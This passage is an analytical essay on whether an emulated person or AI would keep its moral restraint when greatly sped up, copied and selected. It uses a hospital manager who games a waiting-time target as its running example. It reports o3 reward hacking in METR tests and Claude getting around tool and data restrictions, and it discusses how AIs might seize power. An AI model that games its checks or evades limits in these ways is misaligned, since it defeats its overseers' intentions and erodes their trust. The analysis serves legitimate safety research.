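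The argument from the middle range is less reassuring for an emulated person than for an AI. Programmers could in principle keep adjusting an AI's drives as its power grew, whereas the manager's drives evolved for helping a few dozen people, and no one adjusts them when she becomes able to help millions. If her desire to relieve suffering grew in proportion to the number of people she could help, G would rise a great deal while S stayed the same. But her desire may well not grow that much. Most people feel nowhere near a thousand times worse about a thousand deaths than about one, and if she shared this common failing, it would protect her scruples.

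Some writers on AI risk expect scruples to give way because they can make an agent's choices look inconsistent. Yudkowsky has argued that powerful agents will behave as though they are maximizing one consistent measure of value over time, because agents that do not can be made to lose by their own choices. In the standard example, someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A pays a little for each swap and ends up with what she started with and less money. A person who refuses to lie today, knowing that this will lead her to tell five lies later, can look inconsistent in a similar way.

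Carlsmith doubts that much follows from this. The honest person's preferences need not be circular at any one time, since what she cares about on Monday is whether she lies on Monday. Even if her scruples do put her at a disadvantage, the size of the disadvantage matters, and he thinks charisma and energy currently contribute far more to a person's success than immunity to such traps. The manager would have some reason to drop her scruples if they often kept her from getting what she wanted most, but we can't tell from the abstract argument how often that would happen.

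In the comments on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes imagines millions of language models in a sealed virtual world for thousands of subjective years, making scientific and technological progress as humanity has. He argues that something would have to decide which new ideas to keep by judging their results, and that over the centuries the influence of what the models had originally learned from people would fade. A commenter replied that humans doing the same work would also judge ideas by results, but would not become ruthless, because they have social instincts. This reply is strong for an emulation, because the manager's instincts are part of the brain that the computer runs, so later learning can't dilute them as it might dilute habits picked up by imitation. Later learning can still change whom she admires and what she is ashamed of.

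### The nearest permitted route

An agent may obey a moral prohibition and still cause the harm that the prohibition was meant to prevent. Carlsmith discusses this as the problem of the "nearest unblocked neighbor". If an agent badly wants a result and a prohibition blocks one harmful way of getting it, the agent looks for the most similar way that the prohibition does not cover.

Suppose the manager has come to want the lowest possible average wait, but will not turn patients away. The closest alternative is to ask family doctors to hold back complicated cases until they have run more tests, so that the recorded wait starts later. She sees that this is much the same as turning patients away, and rules it out too. She then considers keeping everyone on the list and moving quick operations ahead of slow ones whenever a slot comes free.

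Suppose 90 patients need minor operations and would wait 10 weeks, while 10 need complex ones and would wait 50. The average wait is 14 weeks. But the average counts only patients the hospital has treated, so it falls to 10 weeks if she keeps postponing the complex operations. She has turned nobody away, lied to nobody and discouraged no referrals. She even has a respectable reason for each postponement, because the time one complex operation takes could go to several minor ones. Yet the ten patients are almost as badly off as if she had refused them.

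The argument depends on there being a great many routes to the result, as Carlsmith points out. If nearly every route involved lying, an unwillingness to lie would be almost enough to prevent it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the manager has five scruples and each independently rules out 90% of harmful plans, so that one harmful plan in 100,000 gets past all five. If she can think of 1,000 harmful plans, there is only about a 1% chance that any of them gets through. If she can think of ten million, about a hundred get through, even though her scruples are as strong as before.

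Other people can reduce the number of routes. The ministry could count the time of patients who are still waiting, which would make postponement useless. Carlsmith expects this kind of restriction to do much to prevent AIs of intermediate ability from seizing power, and he criticises pessimists for assuming that an AI would have so many easy ways to seize power that even a slight wish for it would be enough. More thinking time would help the manager find routes but would not in itself create them. She would still have the same operating theatres and surgeons, and the surgeons would still have to cooperate with any plan that involved them.

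The numbers also hold only if her scruples are separate rules with unrelated gaps, and people's scruples probably don't work that way. If she refuses to turn patients away because sick people should not go without care, the same reason counts against postponing the ten for ever. Carlsmith hopes that AIs might similarly learn what underlies people's judgements of acceptable behaviour instead of a list of forbidden acts. Interpretive restraint is largely this ability to see that two differently worded plans do the same wrong. It closes most of the gaps between rules, but some cases remain unclear. For example, a manager who wanted the figure badly enough could spend a long time considering whether a sixty-week wait counts as going without care.

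Carlsmith notes that the argument, if it works at all, also applies to agents who live up to human ideals of virtue, because they could take control by virtuous means. Suppose the manager runs her hospital so well that neighbouring hospitals ask her to run them too. She accepts, tells the truth throughout and improves every one of them. Twenty years later, nobody else knows how to operate the health service and nobody is in a position to refuse her anything. Scruples about lying, cruelty or neglect would not have stopped her. She would have needed a scruple about holding that much power, which most people have had no occasion to develop.

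### Friends with greater power

In March 2020, two AI safety researchers argued about whether ordinary goodness would survive a large increase in power. Worley (2020), in *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1*, argued that building AI that shares human values requires a better understanding of what those values are. Rohin Shah disagreed in the comments. He wrote that he and his friends were all confused about human values, but that he still considered his friends more or less aligned with him. AI systems that were like his friends but superintelligent sounded "broadly fine" to him. Worley replied that the alignment Shah saw in his friends "only works because of lack of optimization power", and that a superintelligence aligned only to that degree would optimize so hard that the alignment would be lost.

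Shah then asked Worley whether the world would be better or worse if a friend became ten times more intelligent, or could stop time for everything except themselves and a laptop with a working internet connection. Worley thought it would be worse. He said that people bumble, so their good and bad actions largely cancel out and leave a small gain or loss. In his view, a much smarter friend who was not exactly right about how to do good could do harm that their ineffectiveness would normally have prevented. He offered dictators as evidence, which Shah disputed. Worley granted that a smarter friend would also foresee consequences better, but he did not expect this to make up for the added risk.

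Worley needs some further assumption to get from the point about cancelling to a net loss. Suppose a friend makes 100 independent decisions a year, and each has a 55% chance of doing one unit of good and a 45% chance of doing one unit of harm. An average year produces a net 10 units of good, and about 13% of years do more harm than good. If the friend becomes a hundred times more powerful, an average year produces a net 1,000 units of good, and the share of harmful years is still about 13%. The net harm in bad years and the net good in good years both grow a hundredfold.

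Two further assumptions would make the friend's new power a bad thing on the whole. The first is that some harm is permanent. If a single bad year could now ruin something beyond repair, the friend would have about a three in four chance of causing such ruin within ten years. The second, on which Worley mainly relies, is Goodhart's law. Great power might lead the friend to the few extreme options where what they aim at differs from what is good, rather than magnify the effects of all their decisions equally. Shah complained that Worley asserted this without arguing for it. That is fair within the exchange, although Worley referred him to an argument elsewhere.

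Worley also thought that observed behaviour leaves too much room for error in judging what people value. Shah answered that in judging his friends he also used a general model of how humans work, drawn partly from evolutionary psychology and partly from imagining what he would do in their place. That is good evidence about their motives, but like the evidence in Salamon's case for emulation, it comes entirely from people of ordinary power.

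Shah's best objection was to ask whether Worley would make a friend ten times stupider, if making them ten times smarter would be bad. Shah thought it would be surprising if people already had exactly the right amount of intelligence. Worley largely accepted the implication. Leaving aside outside threats such as asteroids, he thought humanity would be safer from itself if people were less intelligent. He observed that one chimpanzee's desire for a lot of bananas doesn't put chimpanzees in danger of extinction. Shah thought a well-meaning superintelligence might make harmful mistakes but was unlikely to make catastrophic ones, and would do good overall.

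Much of Worley's case concerns mistakes, and a friend who kept their scruples could still make an enormous one. Restraint matters here because asking what others want is one of the main ways people avoid such mistakes. Shah's time-stopping friend would still want to ask, but everyone they might ask would be frozen until the friend had finished thinking. Whether the friend restarted time to check before acting would depend on how confident the uninterrupted thinking had made them.

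### Understanding without restraint

Some AI systems already work out what people want and then do something else. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program. Instead, o3 found and returned the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed, and disabled part of the timing. When METR asked whether the plan followed the user's intention, o3 answered no ten times out of ten. On another task, instructions not to cheat made almost no difference. Human testers could earn money from high scores, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in the same way, though they occasionally cheated in simpler ways, such as starting their clocks late. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports behaviour closer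 to the nearest permitted route. Anthropic's model Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, with minimal real-world impact. The o3 results show that an agent can understand what someone meant without being restrained by it, so the manager's grasp of the ministry's purpose would not protect her patients unless she also cared about it. The results are much weaker evidence that power weakens restraint, because METR traces the cheating to training that rewards high scores, and such training changes what a system aims at as well as what it can do.

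## The view that restraint would change gradually through drift and selection

On this third view, the hospital manager might keep her restraint through her first day at 10,000 times human speed and still lose it later. Her initial character matters less than how long she runs and how often she is copied, so a ministry that tested her on the first day would learn little about whether restraint would last. Restraint could wear away through drift, a gradual change in what one mind or one culture values. It could also disappear through selection, because employers copy some kinds of people more than others, which changes the population even when no individual changes.

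### Thinking that changes the thinker

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, objected that values could drift under proposals to hand key decisions to an idealised version of a person, such as a simulated self who has thought for ten thousand years. People replied that designing a safe AI takes a great deal of thinking anyway, so there could be nothing wrong with letting a copy of him do it. Armstrong answered that "more thinking" can mean solving a specific problem or changing one's own values, and that ten thousand years of reflection on morality would probably change them.

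Armstrong is much more comfortable with ten copies of himself who each spend a subjective week on a set of theorems and return a proof or a counterexample. No copy lives long enough to change much, and a reader can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. For cases in between, he suggests considering how long the thinking lasts, what kind of problem it addresses and how much information comes back. By those standards, the ministry could fairly safely ask the manager for an operating timetable that wastes less of the surgeons' time. It would be far riskier to ask her to spend ten thousand years deciding what a hospital is for and then do whatever she said.

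How long a mind works on a problem matters even when the problem is technical. A manager who spent fifty subjective years on timetables, treating patients as blocks of operating theatre time, might end up caring less about them, even though nobody had asked her to reconsider anything.

She might foresee the danger and use her first few years to work out how to guard against it. Armstrong expects he would fail if he tried this with only the resources inside the simulation, though he thinks the right social arrangements might help. He points out that nobody would lock a group of AI safety researchers in a house without internet for ten years and trust what they came up with. Researchers now have rivals, colleagues and a surrounding culture that keep their morality grounded, and most of the simulation proposals remove these.

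A kinder design would give the manager a virtual town with a few hundred friends and colleagues. That should keep her sane, but the values of a few hundred isolated people can drift as a group. Ordinary life also changes people's values, and a well-designed town might change hers less than the same number of years outside. Supervision would still be difficult, because even if she changed no faster per subjective year than people do now, the ministry would have about 53 minutes to notice each year's change.

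### An economy of copies

In *IF UPLOADS COME FIRST* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson supposes that scientists learn to copy brains into software before anyone can write a human-level AI. A copy of a trained contract lawyer can start work immediately, so anyone who can borrow the price of the hardware can add another lawyer to the market. Some lawyers would agree to be copied as long as the copy's life seemed worth living, so copying would continue until wages fell to the lowest that any of them would accept. A large fraction of all contract lawyers could then be copies of one woman. They would have her values, because copying passes on values far more reliably than raising a child does.

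Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, extends this to a whole society, in which most wages go to copies of the thousand most productive people. On The Jim Rutt Show, he said these minds would typically run at about a thousand times human speed, living a subjective century in a calendar month. He expects a mind to become too fragile to compete with younger ones after roughly a subjective century. Short-lived copies do most of the work, and each ends or retires by the close of its working day.

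Armstrong's worry applies less directly to Hanson's economy, because no worker there thinks for ten thousand years and most copies last no longer than a day. A single working mind has little time to drift, but selection can still operate over a long period because employers keep choosing whom to copy.

In the 1994 essay, Hanson expects the first people chosen for copying to be capable, willing to work for very little, and inclined to value life even when it is hard. Over many rounds of copying, the values that spread would be those that bring a line of copies the greatest long-term financial return. Lenders could speed this up by looking for candidates with "extreme and pliable values", who would be most likely to repay. Even copies of one person would offer lenders some variety. Hanson says that identical twins who live together differ more than twins reared apart, and he expects a member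 of a million-copy family to try even harder to be different, including in values.

### Whether employers would copy the restrained manager

Some of Hanson's predictions are encouraging. He expects families of copies to have reputations and to buy stakes in the firms that employ them, and he thinks the resulting trust would let workers concentrate on being useful instead of gaming evaluations. He also expects most workers to be subjectively old, and older minds to lie less and commit fewer crimes. Workers would also agree to occasional tests in simulations they couldn't tell from reality. A manager who had an unusual chance to cheat would suspect a test and behave loyally, though only for fear of being caught.

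These predictions mostly concern loyalty to the firm, and a firm's aims can differ from its patients' interests. If the ministry paid a hospital according to its average wait, the hospital might welcome a manager who kept postponing complex operations, and she would not be gaming her employer. Hanson also expects successful workers to flatter their bosses more and criticise them less, which would make it harder to tell a boss that a target is hurting people. A lender who looks for pliable values will also favour people who give up their scruples easily.

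Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan thinks selection would go much further. In a review that Hanson answers in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Caplan asks why employers wouldn't mostly copy the most "robot-like" humans, who would serve them without complaint. On Econlib (2016), he argues that this would make economic sense because the owner of docile slaves need not spend anything on frightening them into obedience. Hanson replies that emulated workers might be somewhat more submissive than workers today, but that threats do not motivate the world's most productive people, and that work needing creativity or initiative requires other motives. Caplan responds, in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* on Overcoming Bias, that everything depends on which people get emulated, and that no standard academic theory settles this. Hanson thinks the question makes little difference to most of his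 book, but it matters a great deal to whether emulated minds would keep human restraint.

Employers who copied a manager for her docility would preserve only part of her restraint. The copies would still ask what the ministry meant, but if it did mean them to turn sick patients away, they would do so rather than refuse.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander fears that competition would leave nothing recognisably human. He expects employers to drug and alter emulated workers until they are "effectively inhuman". Hanson replies in Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em* that human habits and mental machinery exist because they helped our ancestors compete, so it makes more sense to repair and repurpose them than to discard them. For example, workers who take breaks get more done, and those who attend only to the immediate task often lose out to colleagues who also build relationships.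 This is a fair reason to expect the social instincts behind pride to survive, though it gives us much less reason to expect any particular view of what the surviving workers would be proud of.

### How fast a small advantage spreads

Suppose that 99 of every 100 emulated hospital managers treat patients fairly, and that one quietly postpones complex operations whenever this helps the figure. Her average wait looks better, so hospitals copy managers like her 10% more in each round of copying. The odds that a randomly chosen manager is of her kind start at 1 to 99 and grow by a factor of 1.1 each round:

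odds after n rounds = (1 ÷ 99) × 1.1ⁿ

Her kind make up about 9% of managers after 24 rounds, about half after 48, and 99% after 96. If a round takes one subjective year and everyone runs at a thousand times human speed, they reach half in about two and a half weeks. An advantage of only 1% per round would delay that to about 460 rounds, or five and a half months. No individual manager changes her values during this time, so testing any one of them for drift would find none.

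If hospitals check what happens to patients and prefer managers who do what was meant, selection favors the fair managers instead. If hospitals copy fair managers 10% more than those who postpone patients, the odds of meeting a manager who postpones patients shrink by a factor of 1.1 each round. After 48 rounds, only about one manager in ten thousand still postpones patients.

Real employers would probably fall between these cases, noticing some of the gaming and missing the rest. Suppose that a manager who postpones patients gets 30% more copies than a fair manager if nobody notices, and no copies at all if somebody does. If the chance of detection in each round is c, the number of managers who do this grows by a factor of 1.3 × (1 − c) relative to the fair managers. They spread if hospitals catch fewer than about 23% of them in each round, and decline if hospitals catch more. Hospitals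 would find it hard to keep catching enough of them, because the managers who escape detection are the ones who get copied, and some of them escape because they are better at hiding what they do.

All of these calculations assume a constant advantage. A ministry that saw complex cases piling up could change its measure, and the advantage might disappear immediately. That would protect patients only if somebody checked for the backlog within a few weeks.

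A fair manager could also try to get around the process by imitating her rivals until copies of her ran every hospital, and then treating patients properly. A manager who cares only about the result, healthy patients, can wait like this as long as she trusts her later self to remember the plan. But a manager who is unwilling to abandon patients cannot follow it, because she would have to postpone these ten operations now. In this kind of competition, a refusal to do certain acts is therefore a greater handicap than a desire for results.

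A small risk of lapses in each generation also adds up over many generations. Caplan supposes that each generation of emulated people has only a 0.5% chance of seizing the property of ordinary humans. Since they live through millennia in one human year, he puts the chance of a seizure within that year at around 40%. Hanson did not dispute the calculation, but replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope" that humans would keep their property, and that he could say little about what would happen after the year or two his book covers.

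### Drift in a whole culture

Hanson later worried about drift as well as selection. *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, on Overcoming Bias, argues that the world's cultures now change their norms and status markers faster than they did a few centuries ago, while differing less from one another and facing less pressure from failure. Hanson thinks norms may be moving away from whatever lets a culture survive, and he takes falling fertility as one sign. Emulated people, and AIs made in our image, would take their key norms from their culture, so they could have the same problem. He sees no reason to expect their natural rate of drift to be very different, but everything about their world would change faster.

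If Byrnes is right about pride, cultural drift could change how the manager behaves without changing any drive in her brain. Her profession might come to admire short queues above everything else, and she would then take pride in keeping queues short.

Hanson sees some hope in selection, which he expects to be much stronger among digital minds. Their wages could fall to subsistence, and groups with bad norms could then succumb to poverty or war, as they did in earlier centuries. But the surviving norms would be those that help a group last and grow, and such a group might not object to leaving ten difficult patients on a list for ever. Hanson would not necessarily count that as a failure. He thinks we should accept changes in digital minds' values that are roughly as large as those biological humans would have made on their own, and he regards strict human control of those minds as a neglected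 downside of AI safety. Armstrong, by contrast, wants to prevent departure from the starting values.

### Saved versions of the same person

Emulated people could be reset to saved copies to limit drift, a remedy that no human institution has had. Hanson estimates that they could afford to save a copy of themselves at least every five subjective minutes. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganism*, considers groups of related copies that are loyal enough to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. In the proposal, as quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, a fresh copy of the same saved state would replace each copy after a short period of work, which would prevent "ideological drift".

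In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) describe how an institution could use saved minds to keep its values stable. They note that people's goals shift with bodily condition, age, social pressure and new arguments. For an important decision, the institution could start up the original mind and tell it only what it needed to know. It could also give several copies the same facts in different orders, and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Earlier versions could question later ones, and a majority vote among many copies would cancel out drift in random directions.

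The ministry could save the manager's mind as it was on her first day, wake a new copy of it every week and show that copy what the working manager had been doing. This would catch slow change that an imagined matron would miss, because the copy would not have gone through the small steps that led there and would be horrified to see a patient postponed for the fourth time.

Hanson objects that resetting people is inefficient. Copies that have adapted to different jobs may be impossible to merge into one mind, and a single version that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Competition would then tend to favor hospitals that didn't reset their managers. Finnveden and colleagues largely avoid this problem by imagining an institution so dominant that it can be inefficient without losing to competitors. They also acknowledge that frequent resets would raise severe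 ethical problems if the minds were human.

Even a ministry that could afford all of this would have to decide which version of the manager to believe. Suppose the working manager explains that she has followed such patients for decades, and that most of those she postpones would have died in surgery. She may have learned something true about medicine, or she may have become good at excusing herself. The saved manager can't tell which without learning what the other has learned, and that might change her in the same way. Finnveden and colleagues say that whether a change is drift or a proper response to new information depends on the goal, and they warn that a short summary can easily make a good decision sound terrible.

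Neither manager can settle the matter by appealing to her own values. The philosopher Agnes Callard told Hanson in the Minds Almost Meeting episode *Can We Change Values?* that a person who criticises her values does so from the point of view of a value she already holds. The saved manager will find the working one callous and will seem naive to her in return.

Somebody else therefore has to choose between them, and in Hanson's economy that is likely to be whoever pays for the hardware. An employer with an archive saved every five minutes could restore the manager as she was before the decades that hardened her. But it could just as easily restore the version from the morning before she first refused an order, and make all its future copies from that one.

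## One mind run faster: what extra thinking time changes

The hospital manager stops looking for plans once she has one that is good enough. If she wants nothing more, she should stop at the same point after a speed-up. But if she stops because looking further takes too long, she may search for much longer once she can think faster, and find plans she would never have reached before. Her values might also change over a long subjective time, but the problem of a longer search could arise on her first day.

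### Good enough

The economist Herbert Simon called this way of choosing satisficing. In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) contrasts it with the classical model of rational choice, in which a person knows all the options, can work out what each would lead to and compare the results on a single scale. Real people have to search for options. They form an idea of how good an option they can expect to find, which Simon calls an aspiration level, and take the first one that meets it.

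*A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1953) gives the example of a man selling his house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price and anything higher as very satisfactory. Classing $16,000 and $25,000 together can make sense if buyers come one at a time and he must answer each before meeting the next, because he never gets to choose between the two offers.

Simon thought that people satisfice largely because they cannot do better. He estimated that eight moves by each player in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. In the 1955 version of *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, he reports that he could examine fewer than 100 lines by looking for a good move instead of the best one. A player who thought 10,000 times faster still could not examine all 10²⁴ variations. A faster manager would therefore still satisfice, but could look a good deal further before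 settling.

Whether she would look further depends on what happens to her aspiration level. Suppose the ministry tells her that an average wait of 12 weeks is good enough, and she agrees. At any speed, she examines plans until she finds one with an expected wait of 12 weeks, then stops. Running faster gets her to the same plan sooner, but she remains as restrained as before because her standard has not changed.

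However, Simon says that aspirations rise when good options are plentiful and fall when they are scarce. A manager who found a 12-week plan before lunch might start to think of 12 weeks as unambitious, and so might the ministry. Simon also says that someone who easily finds satisfactory options may respond by considering a narrower range of them. He does not say which response is more common. He suggests that if aspirations keep adjusting, people might in the long run choose as if they had weighed the benefit of each further look against the time and effort it takes. Then the time and effort of looking would decide when the manager stops, even if she feels that she stops because she is satisfied.

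### The stopping rule for costly search

Suppose the manager scores plans from 0 to 1 by how far they lower the waiting figure. Plans occur to her in random order, every score is equally likely, and examining a plan costs her c on the same scale. She has a plan with a score of z. If the next plan's score, X, is higher, she gains X − z by looking at it. If it is lower, she gains nothing. She should keep looking while the average gain is greater than c, and her threshold is the value of z at which the two are equal:

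E[max(X − z, 0)] = c

The best policy is to accept the first plan that scores z or more. *Applications. Markov Models*, a chapter on stopping problems, proves this is best whether or not she can go back to a plan she passed over.

With equally likely scores, the chance that the next plan beats z is 1 − z, and the average improvement when it does is half of that. The expected gain is therefore (1 − z)²/2, and setting this equal to c gives

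z = 1 − √(2c)

If c is 0.02, her threshold is 0.80. One plan in five meets it, so she examines five on average. If the over-literal plans, such as turning patients away, are the top 1% of the scale, she has a 5% chance of accepting one, because the plan she accepts is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.80 and 1.

If she runs a thousand times faster, and the penalty for examining each plan falls by the same factor, her threshold rises to about 0.994 and she examines about 158 plans. Every plan that meets the new threshold is in the top 1%, so she is certain to accept an over-literal one. The chance of accepting one grows with the square root of the speed-up, reaching 50% at a hundred times human speed and 100% at four hundred. Even at a thousand times human speed, the average score of the plan she accepts rises only from 0.90 to about 0.997.

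This manager cares only about the figure. A manager who recognised and refused over-literal plans would also examine about 158 plans, and would settle on one that scored between about 0.984 and 0.99. Speed would make her more thorough and do no harm, but she would have to refuse plans much more often. At ordinary speed, about one search in twenty would turn up an over-literal plan, while at a thousand times that speed she would find one or two in every search. If she failed to recognise one over-literal plan in ten, the extra speed would raise her chance of accepting one from 0.5% to about 18%.

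Simon doubted that people could apply such a rule exactly, because they would have to estimate the effort and benefit of searching in situations that are already too complicated for them. The numbers also depend on the assumption that the worst plans are at the top of the scale. They illustrate that someone can change from mostly harmless to reliably harmful without wanting anything different, if what had kept her from the extreme plans was how much effort it took to search.

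### Calendar time or felt effort

The calculation divided c by a thousand because it measured the search in calendar time. That is partly right, since patients wait while the manager thinks and the ministry's deadline gets closer. But if each plan takes her a day to examine, then at a thousand times human speed, 158 plans take less than four hours of the hospital's time and 158 days of hers. If she used to stop at five plans because she couldn't face a sixth, she will feel the same way at the faster speed.

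Her cost of looking is probably a mixture. Speed-up shrinks the part that is calendar time and leaves the part that is felt effort or boredom, with these results at a thousand times human speed:

| Share of the original cost that is felt effort | Plans examined, on average | Chance of accepting an over-literal plan |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5 | 5% |
| Half | 7 | 7% |
| A tenth | 16 | 16% |
| None | 158 | 100% |

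Even a little felt effort holds her back a good deal. She would be certain to accept an over-literal plan only if effort made up less than about 0.15% of the original cost.

There is good evidence that people try to avoid mental effort itself, apart from the time it takes. *Need for cognition moderates the relief of avoiding cognitive effort* describes experiments by Kool and colleagues in which people preferred the less demanding of two tasks even when both took equally long and were equally easy to get wrong. It also describes a study in which people were willing to endure physical pain to avoid mental effort. *Wagers for work* similarly distinguishes the burden of a task's mental operations from external burdens, such as the time it takes.

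It is less clear why thinking feels effortful, and the answer affects what a sped-up person would feel. The psychologist Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed that effort is how people experience opportunity cost. *When do we experience effort?* quotes their description of effort as the "experienced measurement of the costs" of continuing a task, especially the cost of not doing something else. On this theory, fatigue is a signal to switch to a more worthwhile task.

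A faster brain can still concentrate on only one demanding thing at a time. Every subjective hour the manager spends on her sixth plan is an hour she can't spend on anything else, so according to Kurzban's theory, speed alone would not make the work feel easier. But under the theory, how hard the work feels also depends on what else she could be doing. At present she could be answering a surgeon's question or going home to dinner. At a thousand times human speed, an hour between two phone calls would feel like about six weeks, and if she had nothing better to do, searching for plans might hardly feel like effort. In a virtual town full of equally fast friends, it would feel like effort again. The people who designed her surroundings would therefore influence how far she searched, probably without realising it.

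Researchers disagree about what explains mental effort. The review *Cognitive Control* treats opportunity cost as one interpretation and says that why some tasks feel harder than others is still under investigation. *Cognitive cost as dynamic allocation of energetic resources* ties the cost of effort to the brain's use of energy. If that is right, an emulation would tire only if the program also modelled a dwindling supply of energy, and an operator could keep that supply full. *When do we experience effort?* rejects accounts based on cost altogether. Whichever theory is right, nobody can say how strongly effort would affect a mind that has no body and experiences weeks between phone calls.

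Even if effort does persist, it is a crude restraint. It discourages the manager from looking for a clever way to postpone difficult patients, but it discourages her just as much from working out what happens to them. People also differ in how unpleasant they find hard thinking, so effort restrains a manager who enjoys it less, however kind she is.

Too little thinking can lead people to pursue the wrong thing. In the 1930s, Simon studied the playgrounds of Milwaukee, which the school board and the public works department ran together. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on what the playgrounds were for, but they argued constantly about how to divide money between maintaining the grounds and supervising the children. Simon concluded that neither could calculate what an extra dollar would do for their shared purpose, so each fell back on a more immediate goal. The public works administrator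 saw a playground as a patch of green in a crowded city, and the recreation administrator saw it as a place where children could play with help from adults.

The waiting figure is a nearer goal of the same sort, standing in for the health of thousands of patients, which is much harder to measure. A manager with years to think might work out how each plan would affect those patients and rely less on the figure. This is the best reason to expect speed to strengthen interpretive restraint. But she would also need facts. The Milwaukee officials lacked the measurements to calculate what their money achieved, and thinking faster would not have supplied them.

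### The cost of asking at high speed

The most direct way to find out what the ministry meant is to ask. If an official takes an hour to reply, a manager at ordinary speed works on something else in the meantime. If she runs a thousand times faster, for her, that hour lasts about 42 days, and at ten thousand times it lasts more than a year. Other people's answers now take much longer compared with her own thinking, so she has more reason than before to guess.

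Suppose she is 90% sure what the ministry wants, and a wrong guess would waste 100 days of her work. Guessing would then waste 10 days on average. At ordinary speed she should ask, since she would wait at most an hour for the answer. At a thousand times that speed, an hour's wait lasts 42 days for her, and she would do better to guess unless she thought her chance of being wrong was above 42%.

This comparison counts only her own time. A wrong guess could also hurt patients, and for them the wait is still an hour. If she gives their interests enough weight, she will ask and wait the 42 days. But someone who has to wait six weeks to settle a small doubt will probably learn to have fewer of them. Asking is a habit as well as a decision, and at present it takes so little time that people rarely have to be conscientious to keep it up.

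She would also have far more questions than anyone could answer. During an official's eight-hour working day she would live through about 333 days, and at five questions a day she would have nearly 1,700 for the official. If the official could answer fifty, she would have to use her own judgement on the other 97%. She could send only the most important questions, but to choose them well she would already need to know which parts of the ministry's purpose she understood least.

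Learning from results would be harder still. A cautious manager at ordinary speed might try a new booking system on one ward for ten weeks and see whether anyone came to harm. If she ran at a thousand times human speed throughout the trial, she would experience those ten weeks as about 190 years, and she would be strongly tempted to trust her own prediction of the result instead of waiting for it. Goodhart's law makes this dangerous, because whatever makes a plan look excellent on paper can also make it fail in practice.

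An emulated person does not have to sit through the wait, because the operator could pause her when she sends a question and restart her when the answer arrives. The hospital would still have to wait. Work that took her a thousand subjective hours would normally be finished in one hour of calendar time, but with ten questions, each needing an hour's pause, it would take eleven. A ministry that cared about getting things right could easily accept that delay, but a hospital whose rivals did not pause their managers might decide that ten questions were too many.

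She will also pause only if she notices that she has something to ask. If she is confident but mistaken, she will carry on, and by the time anyone looks at her work an hour later, she may have spent six weeks building on the mistake.

### Whether reflection favours the letter or the purpose of a rule

When the manager cannot ask what her instructions are for, she has to work it out by thinking. In the best-known experiments on the subject, people who thought for longer paid less attention to what a rule was for.

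Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations*, gave people short stories about written rules. In one, Mary wants to keep her house clean and announces that nobody may wear shoes indoors. A guest in spotless new shoes breaks the letter of this rule but not its purpose, while a guest with filthy bare feet breaks its purpose but not its letter. The researchers randomly assigned 359 people either to judge within four seconds whether someone had broken a rule or to wait at least 15 seconds before answering.

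When the person in the story had broken only the letter of the rule, 52% of the hurried group called it a violation, compared with 67% of the group that had to wait. When the person had broken only the rule's purpose, 43% of the hurried group and 26% of the waiting group called it a violation. Time made almost no difference when letter and purpose pointed the same way. A further experiment with 1,204 people confirmed that people gave the wording more weight when they had a chance to reflect. It also showed that people took account of how obvious a rule's purpose was even under time pressure.

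Cases in which someone follows a rule's wording but defeats its purpose are the most relevant to over-literal pursuit of goals. A manager who meets her target by postponing every complex operation does this, as does the guest with filthy feet. After reflection, people were less likely to say that such a person had broken the rule.

The results do not show that thinking makes people unscrupulous. The participants were judging strangers in brief stories, with nothing at stake, and someone can believe that a plan is within the rules and still refuse to carry it out. The people who waited longer also saw the story again and had to explain their answers in writing, so the wait was not the only difference between the groups.

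Another experiment gives a reason to doubt that the extra seconds made the difference. Engelmann, Hannikainen and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding rule enforcement using drift diffusion models*, asked 119 people to judge similar cases as fast as they could. Participants took longer when a rule's letter and purpose conflicted than they did over the easy cases, but still typically answered in about three seconds. Yet they called breaches of the letter alone violations 65% of the time, and breaches of the purpose alone 26% of the time, almost exactly the figures for the people whom Flanagan and colleagues had made to wait. Engelmann's participants judged twelve cases in a row under each rule, so familiarity with the rule may have had the same effect as reflection in Flanagan's study. A sped-up manager who applied the same target for years would also become very familiar with it.

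Flanagan and colleagues also tested what people respond to when they look past a rule's wording. They told 127 law students about rules with either decent or wicked purposes, such as a speed limit that a king adopts to improve road safety or to amuse himself at his subjects' expense. When someone's action defeated a decent purpose, the students' agreement that the person had broken the rule rose by about two points on a seven-point scale, but defeating a wicked purpose made no significant difference. The students' apparent respect for the rule-maker's intention was largely their own moral judgement of what had happened.

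This suggests that the manager's quick sense that postponing patients "breaks" the target comes from her feeling that it is wrong. Given time, she might conclude that postponing them would comply with the target but still be wrong. Only her belief that it is wrong would then restrain her. There is some evidence that extra seconds do not weaken that kind of moral judgement. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* reports an experiment in which about 1,100 people judged moral dilemmas either under time pressure or after a delay. The hurried group gave utilitarian answers, which favour the best overall result even at someone's expense, in 48.6% of dilemmas and the delayed group in 45.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

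All these experiments compare a few seconds of thinking with a few seconds more. The manager already has days to think about an important plan, so her decisions already reflect any effect of thinking for fifteen seconds instead of four. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, report the suggestion that a delay works by letting people suppress an immediate moral reaction. If so, they argue, even more time should make no difference.

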